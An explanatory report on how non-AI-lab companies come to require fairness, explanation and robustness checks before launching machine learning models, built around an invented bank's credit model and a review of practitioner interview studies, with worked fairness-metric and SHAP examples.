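# How ordinary companies come to require safety checks before launching machine learning

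## What a launch gate is and how it has been studied

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Lenders use it to predict who will repay, hospitals to spot patients at risk, and retailers to rank products. In this report, "ordinary companies" are firms and hospitals that use machine learning in their products or work but are not leading AI laboratories. Their systems can go wrong in ways that routine software testing tends to miss. A model may make more mistakes about one group of people than another, give answers that nobody can explain, or stop working when conditions change. Some companies therefore use launch gates, which are checks they expect a system to pass before release.

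### A credit model on its way to release

Calder Bank is an invented US lender with $40 billion in assets. A product manager in its personal-loans business proposes to replace an old points table with a machine learning model that estimates each applicant's chance of default. The product team includes the manager and the data scientists, engineers and designers who build the model and answer for its results. They train the model on eight years of past loans and buy a score that an outside supplier produces from people's bank transactions. They hope to launch in the spring.

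A compliance officer could ask as early as the proposal stage what information the model will use, since a home address can act as a stand-in for race. Once a working model exists, the officer, or a responsible AI specialist if the bank employs one, can run a fairness check, which tests whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. If the model refuses 30% of women and 22% of men, whether that gap is too large depends on the bank's chosen measure of fairness and the limit it set. If the model fails the check, the team might drop an input, retrain the model, or argue that the gap reflects real differences in risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that argument.

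The bank's lawyers used to have a plain reason to insist on this test. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending, regulators could object to a lending rule that fell harder on a protected group even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this doctrine disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules under the act, abandoned the doctrine (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The change took effect on 21 July (the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026), and two advocacy groups sued over it in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are asking a federal court to strike down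 (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026). Calder's fairness check might therefore rest on state law or only on the bank's own policy, and that basis could change within a year.

The explanation check, which requires that someone be able to say why a model gave a certain output, has firmer legal footing. The same act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, oblige a lender to give specific reasons to an applicant it turns down. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) confirmed that this duty holds even when an algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify its reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew the document, formally titled *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), in May 2025, but the duty comes from the act and the regulation. Calder's compliance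 staff could ask the product team to take a hundred refused test applications and draft the letter each applicant would receive. If the data scientists can report only that several hundred inputs jointly produced a low score, the model fails the check. The team then needs a way to trace scores back to inputs, or a simpler model.

A robustness check tests whether a system still works on unusual, changed or hostile inputs. At a bank, validators tend to run these checks as part of model risk management, a practice in which the bank lists its models, has people other than the builders test them, and monitors them in use. Calder's validators might run the model on loans from a later period than its training data, on forms with missing fields, and on applications where someone has inflated an income.

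US supervisors have long expected this practice of banks, and in April 2026 they rewrote their advice on it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, generally places validation before a model's first use. The agencies accept exceptions, such as an urgent business need, and say it is then sound practice to warn those concerned and to consider limits on use or closer monitoring. They also want the people who challenge a model to have enough "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The agencies state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from this advice, although unsafe practices or breaches of law may still bring action. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative AI from it. The Office of the Comptroller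 of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models in its own notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Deciding what happens after a failed test is separate from the test itself, and software can make that decision unusually visible. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate for AI systems that look up documents before they answer. Each measurement has one of three modes. In "observe" mode, a failure appears in the results and changes nothing. In "review" mode, it sends the case to a person. In "block" mode, it stops the release, and one blocked test case is enough to block the whole set. Missing evidence never counts as a pass. Under a scheme like this, Calder's eight-point gap could lead to a launch, a human review or a halt, depending only on the mode somebody had chosen beforehand.

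### Four conditions a company may be in

| Condition | At Calder Bank | If the fairness check would fail |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nobody compares refusal rates between groups. | The bank launches without knowing about the gap. |
| Check by a volunteer | A data scientist who cares about the problem runs the comparison on her own initiative. | She tells the product manager, who may or may not act. The next model may get no check at all. |
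| Compulsory advisory review | Bank policy obliges the team to submit every credit model to reviewers. | The reviewers write up the gap. The team may launch anyway. |
| Compulsory review with stopping power | Policy also gives the reviewers formal authority to block or delay a launch. | The launch waits until the team fixes the gap or the reviewers accept its reasons. |

Only the compulsory reviews are launch gates. The volunteer's checks may be just as good, but the bank does not expect models to pass them, and they end when she changes jobs.

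Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science and collected details of eight internal review boards. Five of the boards had decision power and three did not. Five of the eight boards had volunteer members, including two with decision power, so product teams cannot always ignore volunteer reviewers. Some boards also approved systems with conditions, an outcome between a pass and a halt.

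Formal authority can also go unused. Researchers who study organisations call the gap between formal policy and what staff do "decoupling". If Calder granted the urgent-need exception to every model whose launch date was close, its reviewers could rarely stop a launch, despite having the formal authority to do so.

### The people around the gate

The product team controls the code and usually the timetable, and it bears the consequences of a delay. A responsible AI team, the staff who work to find and reduce harms from a company's AI products, often controls neither the code nor the timetable. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who did this work at US technology companies. One said, "We had no actual responsibility for any product," and that team had to find products to work on. Five of the 26 did the work as contractors or volunteers.

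Legal and compliance staff start from a stronger position, because managers already expect to listen to them about regulators. They more often struggle to turn a duty such as "give specific reasons" into something an engineer can build and test. A review board, an internal committee that examines algorithms before or after deployment, can bring these staff and engineers together. On the two finance boards that Hadley and colleagues describe, the members were model risk officers who consulted data scientists as needed.

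The outside supplier may never attend a meeting. The Federal Reserve guidance treats validation of a vendor's product as part of sound practice, even though the vendor may keep its code, data and methods to itself. The supplier may also lack information it needs. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) notes that a provider that wants to audit its own system for bias may find that a customer holds the sensitive data. Calder's supplier could not easily compare its transaction score across groups of applicants because the bank has the applicants' details, and the bank cannot see how the supplier computes the score, so each would need the other's help to run the check.

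### What researchers have looked at

Most of the evidence on how companies adopt such checks comes from asking practitioners, meaning anyone who works on a machine learning product, from engineers and data scientists to designers and product managers. A review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers 161 empirical studies of practitioners. Its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Los Angeles, and all of them have published studies of the kind they reviewed.

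They began with 45 papers they already knew. They then ran keyword searches in four computer science databases and narrower searches in others, including PubMed and Web of Science, where they read only the first 300 results for each query. Finally, they followed citations backwards and forwards until they found no new papers. They accepted peer-reviewed work published between 2018 and August 2025, and the oldest paper they found dates from 2019. The yearly count rose from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024.

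The review covers responsible AI in general, including privacy and ethics training, rather than launch gates in particular. The search string in its appendix includes "fairness", "bias" and "safety" but not "robustness" or any word for a release. Following citations may have recovered some of what the string missed. The review also excludes work without human participants, which rules out audits of published documents and companies' own accounts of their methods. Most of the studies concern predictive systems like Calder's rather than generative AI.

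Most of the 161 papers (106) used interviews, while 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and two ran controlled experiments. These counts overlap because some papers combined methods. The average interview study had 27 participants and the average survey had 201. The review reports that interview samples ranged from 12 to 55 people, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25.79. One of these figures must be wrong, because numbers in that range cannot have a standard deviation much above 21.5.

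Deng and colleagues also give conflicting figures for where participants live. They first count 130 papers with participants from the United States (around 80% of the total), 62 with participants from the United Kingdom or Europe, and only nine with participants from Asia. In a later passage, they give the US share as 38.42% and the UK share as 14.21%. These later figures probably describe the authors' own countries instead. The review includes 73 papers with US-based authors, and its 16.7% share for UK-based authors works out at 27 papers. Those counts are 38.42% and 14.21% of 190, which could be the total when a paper with authors in several countries is counted once for each. The 130 therefore looks like the better figure for participants, though it would be worth checking against the underlying database. Either way, the participants are heavily Western, and the findings may not carry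 over to a lender in Jakarta or Lagos.

The methods also suit different questions about adoption. An interview can show how a check became compulsory at one company, who resisted and what changed their minds, but interviews with 27 people who agreed to talk cannot establish how common the check is. Surveys can estimate how common it is if the sample is sound and respondents describe what their company does rather than what its policy says. Audits of documents, such as the model cards in which developers state a model's purpose and test results, can show what companies wrote down without relying on memory, but a completed document does not show whether anyone delayed a launch because of it. Only an experiment that randomly assigns a check to some people and not others can isolate its effect. Such experiments are scarce, and randomising engineers doing a short task is far easier than randomising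 companies deciding on a policy.

This affects how far we can rely on the review's conclusions. Deng and colleagues report that more than 120 of the 161 papers describe companies giving responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Several of those papers may draw on the same few employers, so the count doesn't show how many companies do this. They also conclude that the work lasts better when companies build it into existing steps such as product reviews and launch gates. This is plausible, and practitioners say similar things across many studies, but the evidence comes mostly from one-off conversations, and few researchers have gone back to see what lasted. One who did, Emmanuelle Vaast, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

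Many of the samples come from large technology firms. In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, 18 of the 26 interviewees worked at companies with between 80,000 and 300,000 employees, and the rest at firms with 300 to 3,000. The researchers recruited people who worked on AI ethics, partly through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and did not seek out legal or policy teams. This suited their question of how such staff influence products, but it left out many of the people who would run a gate at Calder Bank. Deng and colleagues list compliance officers, legal teams and procurement staff among the roles that need more study. They also report that startups find it harder than large technology companies to support this work.

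Ordinary companies do not necessarily lag behind technology firms. In the study by Hadley and colleagues, all four interviewees in health and both in finance reported having a review board, compared with one of the five in technology. The numbers are tiny, and the researchers found some of their participants at a conference on fairness and accountability, but the results suggest that evidence from technology firms could understate how often a bank or a hospital already has a gate.

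## What practitioners say about fairness checks

Before Calder Bank can run a fairness check, someone has to decide which numbers to compare, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose the bank tests its loan model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model approves 600 men and 450 women. Calder's policy uses the four-fifths rule, which requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. The women's rate of 45% is only 75% of the men's rate of 60%, so the model fails. An earlier version that refused 30% of women and 22% of men would have passed, because its approval rates were 70% and 78%, and 70 is about 90% of 78.

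Suppose that 500 of the men and 400 of the women would repay a loan. The model approves 450 of those men and 360 of those women, or 90% of each group. The same model would pass if Calder's gate had required "equal opportunity", which means equal approval rates among people who would repay.

| What the bank compares | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals among all applicants (four-fifths rule) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | Fails, with a ratio of 0.75 |
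| Approvals among those who would repay (equal opportunity) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | Passes |
| Approvals among those who would default | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 600 (15%) | Fails "equalised odds", which requires equal rates among repayers and among defaulters |

The problem is that the model approves men who would default at twice the rate of women who would. If the data scientists could make it refuse 75 more of those men, it would approve 525 men and 450 women, a ratio of 0.86, and pass all three tests. It would also pass if it approved 90 more women who would default, but those women would then have loans they could not repay. Passing the tests is therefore little evidence that a fix helped anyone. Calder also sees repayment only from people it has lent to, so it has to estimate how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

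Elizabeth Watkins and Jiahao Chen object that the four-fifths rule, the source of the 0.8 threshold, is not the legal test of discrimination. It is a rule of thumb from US hiring guidance for spotting cases that deserve a closer look. A disparate-impact case also depends on whether the employer or lender had a good reason for its practice and whether a less harmful alternative existed. Some fairness toolkits turn the rule of thumb into a pass mark. Calder may still choose 0.8 as its limit, but its lawyers should not treat a score of 0.81 as a defence.

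### How a check starts

Early research suggests that few product teams had got as far as choosing a fairness measure. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 large companies, then analysed 267 responses to an anonymous survey. The interviewees worked on products such as chatbots, image captioning, web search and tutoring software. The researchers recruited partly by contacting teams whose products had drawn press reports of bias, and acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually motivated as a result.

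Even these teams often learned about serious problems from customers or journalists. A software engineer said that a team has to release its model and will hear about unfairness "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious issues only after release. Interviewees contrasted this with security, where their teams looked for risks in advance. Teams that start from a complaint also tend to test only for the problem the customer reported. A manager of a translation product wanted a way to find a hundred more examples of a reported failure, so that colleagues would find it harder to dismiss as a one-off.

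Only about a quarter of the survey's respondents saw the questions about fairness measures and automated fairness tests. Of those, 23% (roughly 16 people) said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness measures, and 20% (roughly 14 people) said the same of automated tests. These are too few people for a reliable estimate of how common such checks were. A broader question gives a better sense of teams' priorities. In response to it, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and 21% said their team prioritised it a lot or a great deal.

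Other checks begin with an employee who keeps raising the subject. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist written with 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies. The researchers interviewed 14 people and drafted a list covering six stages, from the first idea for a system to monitoring it after launch. They revised it in two rounds of workshops, where participants marked the items their teams would find easy or hard.

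These practitioners said their fairness work depended on who happened to notice a problem and who sat nearby. One said that without a checkpoint for raising concerns, the only way to raise them was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Others worried that speaking up would harm their careers. They liked the idea of a checklist partly because it would make asking awkward questions routine. An order from above could help too. One participant called the effect "magic" when a chief technology officer told staff to think about ethics, but could only publicise a list of questions and hope that managers would make people use it.

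Customers and regulators can also prompt a fairness check. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 people whose projects spanned 23 countries. A data science manager said that fairness would lose out unless someone explicitly framed it as a product requirement. In several projects nobody did, and the team went ahead without it.

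Some cities and countries now impose legal duties concerning fairness, as New York City does by requiring bias audits of certain hiring tools, but legal duties do not guarantee that a company tests for fairness. One developer in the study by Boufaied and colleagues said that a regulatory officer recorded fairness in an ethics document, which then went through an approval process, but also said that the team had no fairness measures and looked only at accuracy. The two answers may concern different projects. If they concern the same one, it would be an example of decoupling, because the company had a document about fairness but did not compare results between groups.

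### Choosing the measure and the groups

Even teams that want to check for fairness find the checks hard to design. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues studied 33 practitioners on ten teams at three technology companies. They first interviewed a product or program manager from each team, then led workshops in which teams planned a "disaggregated evaluation", which measures a system's performance separately for each group of people. Seven of the ten teams completed the workshops, including one that built a fraud detector, the product closest to Calder's.

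The teams struggled to choose a performance measure, decide which groups mattered most and find suitable data. They also had little contact with the people their systems affected, and business pressures led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. At a bank, the same pressures could lead a team to test its model on the largest groups of borrowers but not on a small immigrant community.

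The researchers left two to six weeks between the two workshop sessions and encouraged teams to continue planning in the meantime. No team had discussed the topics again by the second session, even though the participants had volunteered for a study on fairness, had a researcher to guide them, and had a half-finished plan to work from. Some teams did have other fairness work under way.

The groups to check also depend on the product. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that people tend to start with ethnicity and gender, but that for software that marks essays, the important division might be between native and non-native speakers. At Calder, the important group might be applicants with little credit history, many of whom are young or new to the country. A policy that listed only race and sex would not cover them.

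The checklist that Madaio and colleagues produced has teams define their own fairness criteria and sets no thresholds, because some participants feared that teams would game any fixed target. I find the worry reasonable, but this solution lets the team under review pick the standard it has to meet.

Some engineers have invented their own fairness measures. For *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025), Yan, Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 people at seven large technology companies who build recommender systems, the software that ranks posts, videos or products for each user. The interviews took place in 2022, three years before publication. The interviewees said they ended up writing more than five new measures for each project, mostly from intuition and experience, because published ones rarely fitted. For example, a measure designed to compare two groups is little use to an engineer who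 has to compare thousands.

About half of the 11 practitioners had trouble reusing fairness measures that colleagues had written. They could find the code, but nobody had recorded what it was for. Without that record, two teams at one company could test similar models in different ways and reach opposite conclusions, and a reviewer would have no written reason to prefer either.

### Missing data on race and sex

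Calder's comparison of men and women is possible only if the bank knows each applicant's sex, and it may not. Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as home mortgages. Other companies have this information but keep it from the people who build the models. Seven of the 11 engineers in the study by Yan and colleagues said their company did not share sensitive details such as race and gender with them. Privacy rules can also prevent a company from checking whether it treats people fairly. Interviewees told Holstein and colleagues that schools and US privacy law often stop makers of educational software from collecting such details about pupils.

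Teams have tried several substitutes. Some used information about places or organisations, such as the ethnic make-up of a school or region, but every team that described this to Holstein and colleagues soon gave up for lack of time and staff. A company may also know a school's make-up without knowing that only the pupils in its gifted programme use the software. Calder would face the same problem with neighbourhoods, since the people who apply for a loan may differ from those who live nearby.

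Another option is to guess people's demographics. A team working on automated hiring built a tool that estimated sex and ethnicity from people's names and internet addresses. A data scientist on the team described the tool as buggy, and the team decided against using it. Interviewees worried that such a tool could introduce its own biases and would therefore need to be audited too.

Wrong guesses can also hide a real gap. Suppose Calder infers sex from first names and gets one in five wrong in each group, and the mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan. The 1,000 applicants it labels as men would be 800 men and 200 women, and the model would approve about 570 of them. The 1,000 it labels as women would be 800 women and 200 men, with about 480 approvals. The ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.84, so the model would pass the four-fifths test when it should fail.

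Some teams check fairness without personal data by changing the input. A participant in the study by Boufaied and colleagues gave a chatbot Christian and Muslim versions of the same query and compared the answers. This works well when the sensitive detail appears in the text. Calder would learn less from it, because its model receives no entry for race to swap, only stand-ins such as a home address.

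Another participant removed gender and city from a model's inputs and judged the result fairer. Removing an input can be sensible, but if the team also deletes the gender data, it can't measure whether the change worked.

Researchers have proposed encryption that would let a company use sensitive data only for audits. Interviewees told Holstein and colleagues that this technology would solve at most half the problem, because they would still have to persuade customers and policymakers that it was safe. A couple suggested leaving the data where it is and letting local staff, such as hospital clinicians, use what they know about their own patients.

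### How deadlines shrink a check

A team that has a measure and the data still has to fit the check in before the launch date. In the checklist study, a software engineer told Madaio and colleagues, "I get paid to go fast," explaining that competitors released something every week. A product manager in the same study said that when time ran short, teams first dropped whatever was not part of an official process.

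Nine of the 11 recommender engineers spent roughly 5% of their working time on bias, or about two hours in a 40-hour week, and the other two spent up to 10%. Seven said more time would help but were neutral about spending it. Their managers rewarded other results, and one engineer said that improving the "important" measures had more impact. Somebody was on call to fix a model if it crashed, but nobody treated an unfair model as that kind of emergency.

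Late reviews made things harder. Every company in the study had a fairness team under one name or another, but it typically gave feedback after the engineers had begun testing the model with real users. Some comments referred to a version the engineers had already replaced. Most interviewees could decide whether to act on the feedback, so the review was advisory and the fairness staff had to bargain for changes.

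Engineers at the same companies responded differently to lawyers. One engineer said that when the legal team refused a request for data, "it is a clear No". The lawyers had more authority than the fairness teams, but they also came in earlier and gave clearer instructions, and engineers said they wanted fairness guidance of that kind. Eleven interviews cannot show which of these differences mattered most, particularly since Yan and colleagues did not interview the lawyers or the fairness teams.

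Discovering problems late also pushes teams towards quick repairs. Collecting more training data was the most common remedy among survey respondents who had tried to fix a fairness problem, at 73%, but a developer told Holstein and colleagues that it could take two weeks to learn whether the extra data had helped. Several teams preferred small patches. One found that its image captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses, and replaced both words with "healthcare professional". That may work well for a caption, but in other cases blocking particular outputs created new unfairness for some users, and a credit model's output can't be replaced with a vaguer word.

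Companies can protect time for a fairness check by adding it to an existing review or meeting. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the 2020 checklist to their own work. Three had used it before. One participant proposed adding it to the privacy review, because colleagues were already tired of reviews. Another, a data science manager who consulted on health projects, set aside part of a half-day opening meeting for an ethics checklist. When someone later asked why a model included race, the team could refer to that discussion.

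The exercise also showed that a general checklist leaves teams with much to work out themselves. One item asked teams to consider who would gain or lose power from the system. A participant liked the question but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Participants mostly expected a product or project manager to adapt the list, but they were unsure who should decide whether the team had completed an item properly. If the product manager also makes that decision, the same person will be responsible for approving the fairness check and meeting the launch date.

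### Whether fairness testing has become routine

Some findings suggest progress. All 11 recommender engineers said they had an explicit duty to look for bias, whereas more than a third of respondents to the 2019 survey said their teams gave fairness no priority. Vaast's repeat interviews also suggest that practitioners take AI ethics more seriously than they used to. But the duty to look for bias can amount to only two hours a week, and practitioners who take ethics seriously don't necessarily run tests. None of these studies shows that fairness testing has become routine since 2023.

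In the most recent interviews, Boufaied and colleagues asked 26 people how they weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. By contrast, 16 described leaving fairness out of the decision, while six treated it as negotiable and four as a core value. One of the six would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. Two of the four said they would extend the deadline if they had to. Eleven of the 26 used no technique to promote fairness, and ten said their organisations did not document fairness requirements.

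The study gives conflicting counts of how participants measured fairness. In one table, three used measures that compare groups or individuals, 12 did little or no evaluation, and 11 relied on general performance measures such as accuracy. In another, the numbers are two, eight and 16. In both tables, very few participants made the kind of comparison that Calder's gate requires.

Relying on accuracy to judge fairness is a mistake. One participant said that a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. Calder's model would pass that test, because it makes the right decision for 800 of the 1,000 men and 870 of the 1,000 women, an overall accuracy of 83.5%. Yet it approves women at three-quarters of the rate for men.

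Boufaied and colleagues recruited mainly through an open LinkedIn call that did not mention fairness, so they probably reached more people with no special interest in the subject than Holstein and colleagues did. But their participants had only about four and a half years' experience on average, many had research jobs, and the team did not systematically record company size. They found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions, and suggest that the weakness is industry-wide, but 26 people in 23 countries are too few to support that conclusion. The contrast with the recommender engineers may be due more to the difference between small teams and very large companies than to any change over time.

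Their finding fits a wider pattern. Boufaied and colleagues list several studies in which fairness came second to a project's main goals, including one by Smith and colleagues, who interviewed 21 senior practitioners about testing in 2025. The review by Deng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. However, these studies are not all independent, because Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-wrote the Holstein study and all three of the Madaio studies.

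Even with the right tools, a company could run every test in Calder's table and still launch a model that failed them. The data science manager who wanted fairness written into product requirements had the most thorough methods in the Boufaied study, with several group measures, model cards and fairness discussions built into planning meetings. Yet the researchers also count this manager among those who put deadlines first.

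Three of the 26 participants worked in finance or banking. A data scientist in Brazil checked whether accuracy varied with characteristics such as gender and age. A software engineer in Canada put fairness ahead of new features, but the study also lists this engineer among those who put usability ahead of fairness. An engineer in Sri Lanka, who worked in both banking and telecommunications, said that colleagues passed on fairness requirements in meetings and nobody wrote them down.

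## What practitioners say about explanation checks

An explanation check is harder to define than a fairness check, which gives Calder Bank a number to compare with a limit. What counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking, so one explanation rarely suits everyone. Calder's data scientists want explanations that help them find bugs. Before approving a launch, its validators want to know whether the model relies on sensible information. Customer service staff have to answer applicants the bank refused, and loan officers who can overrule the model need to judge when to do so.

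### How SHAP divides up a score

Many companies start with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a feature-attribution method. It divides a model's output among its inputs, or features, using a formula from game theory for sharing winnings among players who cooperated.

Suppose Calder's model used only two features, an applicant's income and number of overdrafts in the past year, and the bank refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 15%. Maria earns $30,000 and had five overdrafts, and the model puts her chance of default at 24%. SHAP explains this figure by comparing it with a baseline, which here is the model's prediction for a reference applicant who earns $70,000 and had no overdrafts. A data scientist runs the model on all four combinations of the two applicants' incomes and overdraft counts.

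| Income | Overdrafts | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| $70,000 (reference) | 0 (reference) | 4% |
| $30,000 (Maria's) | 0 (reference) | 8% |
| $70,000 (reference) | 5 (Maria's) | 12% |
| $30,000 (Maria's) | 5 (Maria's) | 24% |

Maria's risk is 20 points higher than the reference applicant's, and SHAP divides those 20 points between income and overdrafts. If the data scientist changes the income first, the risk rises from 4% to 8%, so income accounts for 4 points and overdrafts for the other 16. If she changes the overdrafts first, they account for 8 points and income for 12. SHAP averages the results from the two orders, which gives income 8 points and overdrafts 12.

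In practice the software usually averages over many reference applicants, and it has to estimate the answer because there are too many combinations of features to calculate them all. Two features have four combinations, 20 have more than a million, and Calder's real model has several hundred features.

The data scientist can use these numbers to look for errors in the data. If overdrafts had appeared to lower Maria's risk, the data scientist would suspect that the outside supplier had coded them wrongly, and could rerun the model to check.

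Maria can't rerun the model, and the numbers could easily mislead her. Avoiding the overdrafts would have cut her risk by 16 points, to 8%, and she would have got the loan. But if she hears that overdrafts added 12 points, she might think that avoiding them would have cut her risk by only 12 points, to 12%. She would also have got the loan with the overdrafts if her income had been $70,000. She can't tell from the two SHAP figures that either change would have been enough.

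Explanations also depend on who the applicant is compared with. If Calder compared Maria with someone who earned $70,000 and also had five overdrafts, income would account for the whole difference. Both calculations are correct, but they would lead the bank to give her different main reasons for the refusal.

A counterfactual explanation may suit her better. It describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as having no overdrafts. But someone at the bank still has to choose which changes to mention, since telling her to earn another $40,000 is not much help.

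### Who used explanations in the early studies

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), the first interview study on the subject, found that companies mostly produced explanations for their own engineers. It covered roughly 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led their interviews. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than a typical company was.

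The researchers list eight uses of explanations. Five were for engineers, the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none were for the people affected by the decisions.

One company used explanations to debug software that detected drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers checked which parts of the image affected each model's output and found that a detector for raised cheeks relied mainly on the mouth. The model had learned the wrong cue because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The method worked well for single videos, but the engineers found no good way to combine the results from 100 million frames.

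An insurer tried and failed to explain its insurance prices to customers. It wanted to show each driver which past customers had most influenced their price, and expected these to be similar drivers. The method instead picked out highly unusual drivers who influenced everybody's price, and it was also too slow to use.

Another firm helped lenders explain their credit models with SHAP-style figures. It converted each feature's share into a percentage, so a customer might hear that "55% of the decision was decided by your age". For Maria, the split would be 60% overdrafts and 40% income. The firm hoped to give applicants these explanations eventually but had not yet done so. A US lender would have an extra reason to hesitate over the age example, because the law restricts how lenders may use age.

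Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found more interest in explanations among people outside the engineering team. They interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, including five in banking or finance. They recruited people who had dealt with understanding a model, starting with their own acquaintances, so the interviews are not evidence of how common such work was.

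A data scientist at a bank said that when it refused a loan, its sales representatives were often more curious about the reason than the customer was. The head of AI at a business lender said that representatives wanted explanations they could use to turn refusals into approvals. Such an explanation could help Maria if a representative advised her to clear her overdrafts and apply again in six months, but it could hurt the bank if the representative told her to run up the overdrafts in an account that Calder can't see.

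A data scientist who worked on models for intensive care said that explaining a prediction might not be enough, because doctors would rather know which aspects of a patient's condition they could change. A list of SHAP values does not show this, since the largest value may belong to something doctors cannot change, such as the patient's age.

### What makes an explanation compulsory

An explanation becomes a launch requirement when somebody who can withhold approval or payment insists on it. At banks, that person is often a risk officer. A data engineer at a major bank told Hong and colleagues that data scientists there had to submit an application explaining why they needed a model and whom it would affect, and had to convince the model risk officer that it would not be biased. Before building a model, some teams in heavily regulated industries also wrote a paper with their auditors explaining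 what every feature meant.

Data scientists in finance told Bhatt and colleagues that, because of regulation, every model had to pass an internal audit by risk and legal staff before the company could use it, and that they saw explanations as a way to pass. In other organisations, the pressure to explain models came from executives who had published principles on AI. One researcher said that senior staff had strongly promoted explanations, and that the work sometimes became a box to tick.

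The demand for explanations is less settled outside banking. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Nine of the 14 worked for suppliers of AI systems and four worked in the car industry. Four of the 14 said the law required explanations for their current system. Others mentioned customers' requests, internal standards or the risk a system posed to people. Requests also came after release, when a system had disappointed its users.

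A customer who asks for an explainable system may not know what that involves, so practitioners had to find out, mostly case by case, what the customer would accept. The researchers recorded no standard practice for eight of the 14 practitioners, including two who used SHAP. Ten said they had trouble communicating with people without a technical background, the most common complaint in the study.

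Nine participants also described good reasons to limit explanations, which can conflict with security or privacy. One worked on detecting fraudulent car insurance claims and pointed out that a detailed explanation of why a claim looked suspicious would help future fraudsters. Calder would have the same worry about its fraud models. It could give its validators the full explanation and its customers a shorter one, but then it would need two explanation checks.

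More recent interviews in finance suggest that explanation matters most when compliance depends on it. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals in 2025, including executives, developers and regulators. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites, and regarded a system that lacked either as a liability, however transparent it was. Ease of understanding influenced whether staff trusted and used the system, so a model that nobody understands might pass its launch checks and then go unused. For lenders, though, compliance itself requires explanation, because the law obliges them to give refused applicants specific reasons.

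Explaining the model may also leave out much of what people want to know. For *Explaining Machine Learning Practice*, Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2024) carried out an ethnography with a large financial services company, studying people closely at work. They found many kinds of explanation in use at once, and argue that researchers should pay less attention to the model and more to how people build and use it. At Calder, Maria might ask why the bank refuses people at 15% and not at 25%, or why it bought a score from an outside supplier. SHAP cannot answer either question, because managers made those decisions. Gutierrez Lopez and Halford still see value in technical explanations, partly because they establish that a company ought to explain itself at all.

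### Why "explainable" is hard to test

A policy that only requires a model to be explainable gives a reviewer nothing to measure. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) quotes a more precise formula from Köhl and colleagues (2019), in which a requirement must name the audience, the context, the thing to explain and the aspect of it that matters. Calder could require that refused applicants be able to identify the main reasons for the refusal from the bank's letter. It could then show sample letters to 50 people and count how many identify the reasons correctly. The bank would still have to decide whether 40 out of 50 was enough, and people could understand a letter even if the reasons in it were wrong.

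Companies have often relied on tests that are easier to run. In the study by Bhatt and colleagues, the organisation judged the explanations it gave loan officers by "completeness", which requires the features' shares to add up to the whole difference in the score. Maria's 8 and 12 points pass because they add up to the 20-point difference. SHAP's formula guarantees this, so the test can catch a calculation error but doesn't show whether a loan officer understood the explanation.

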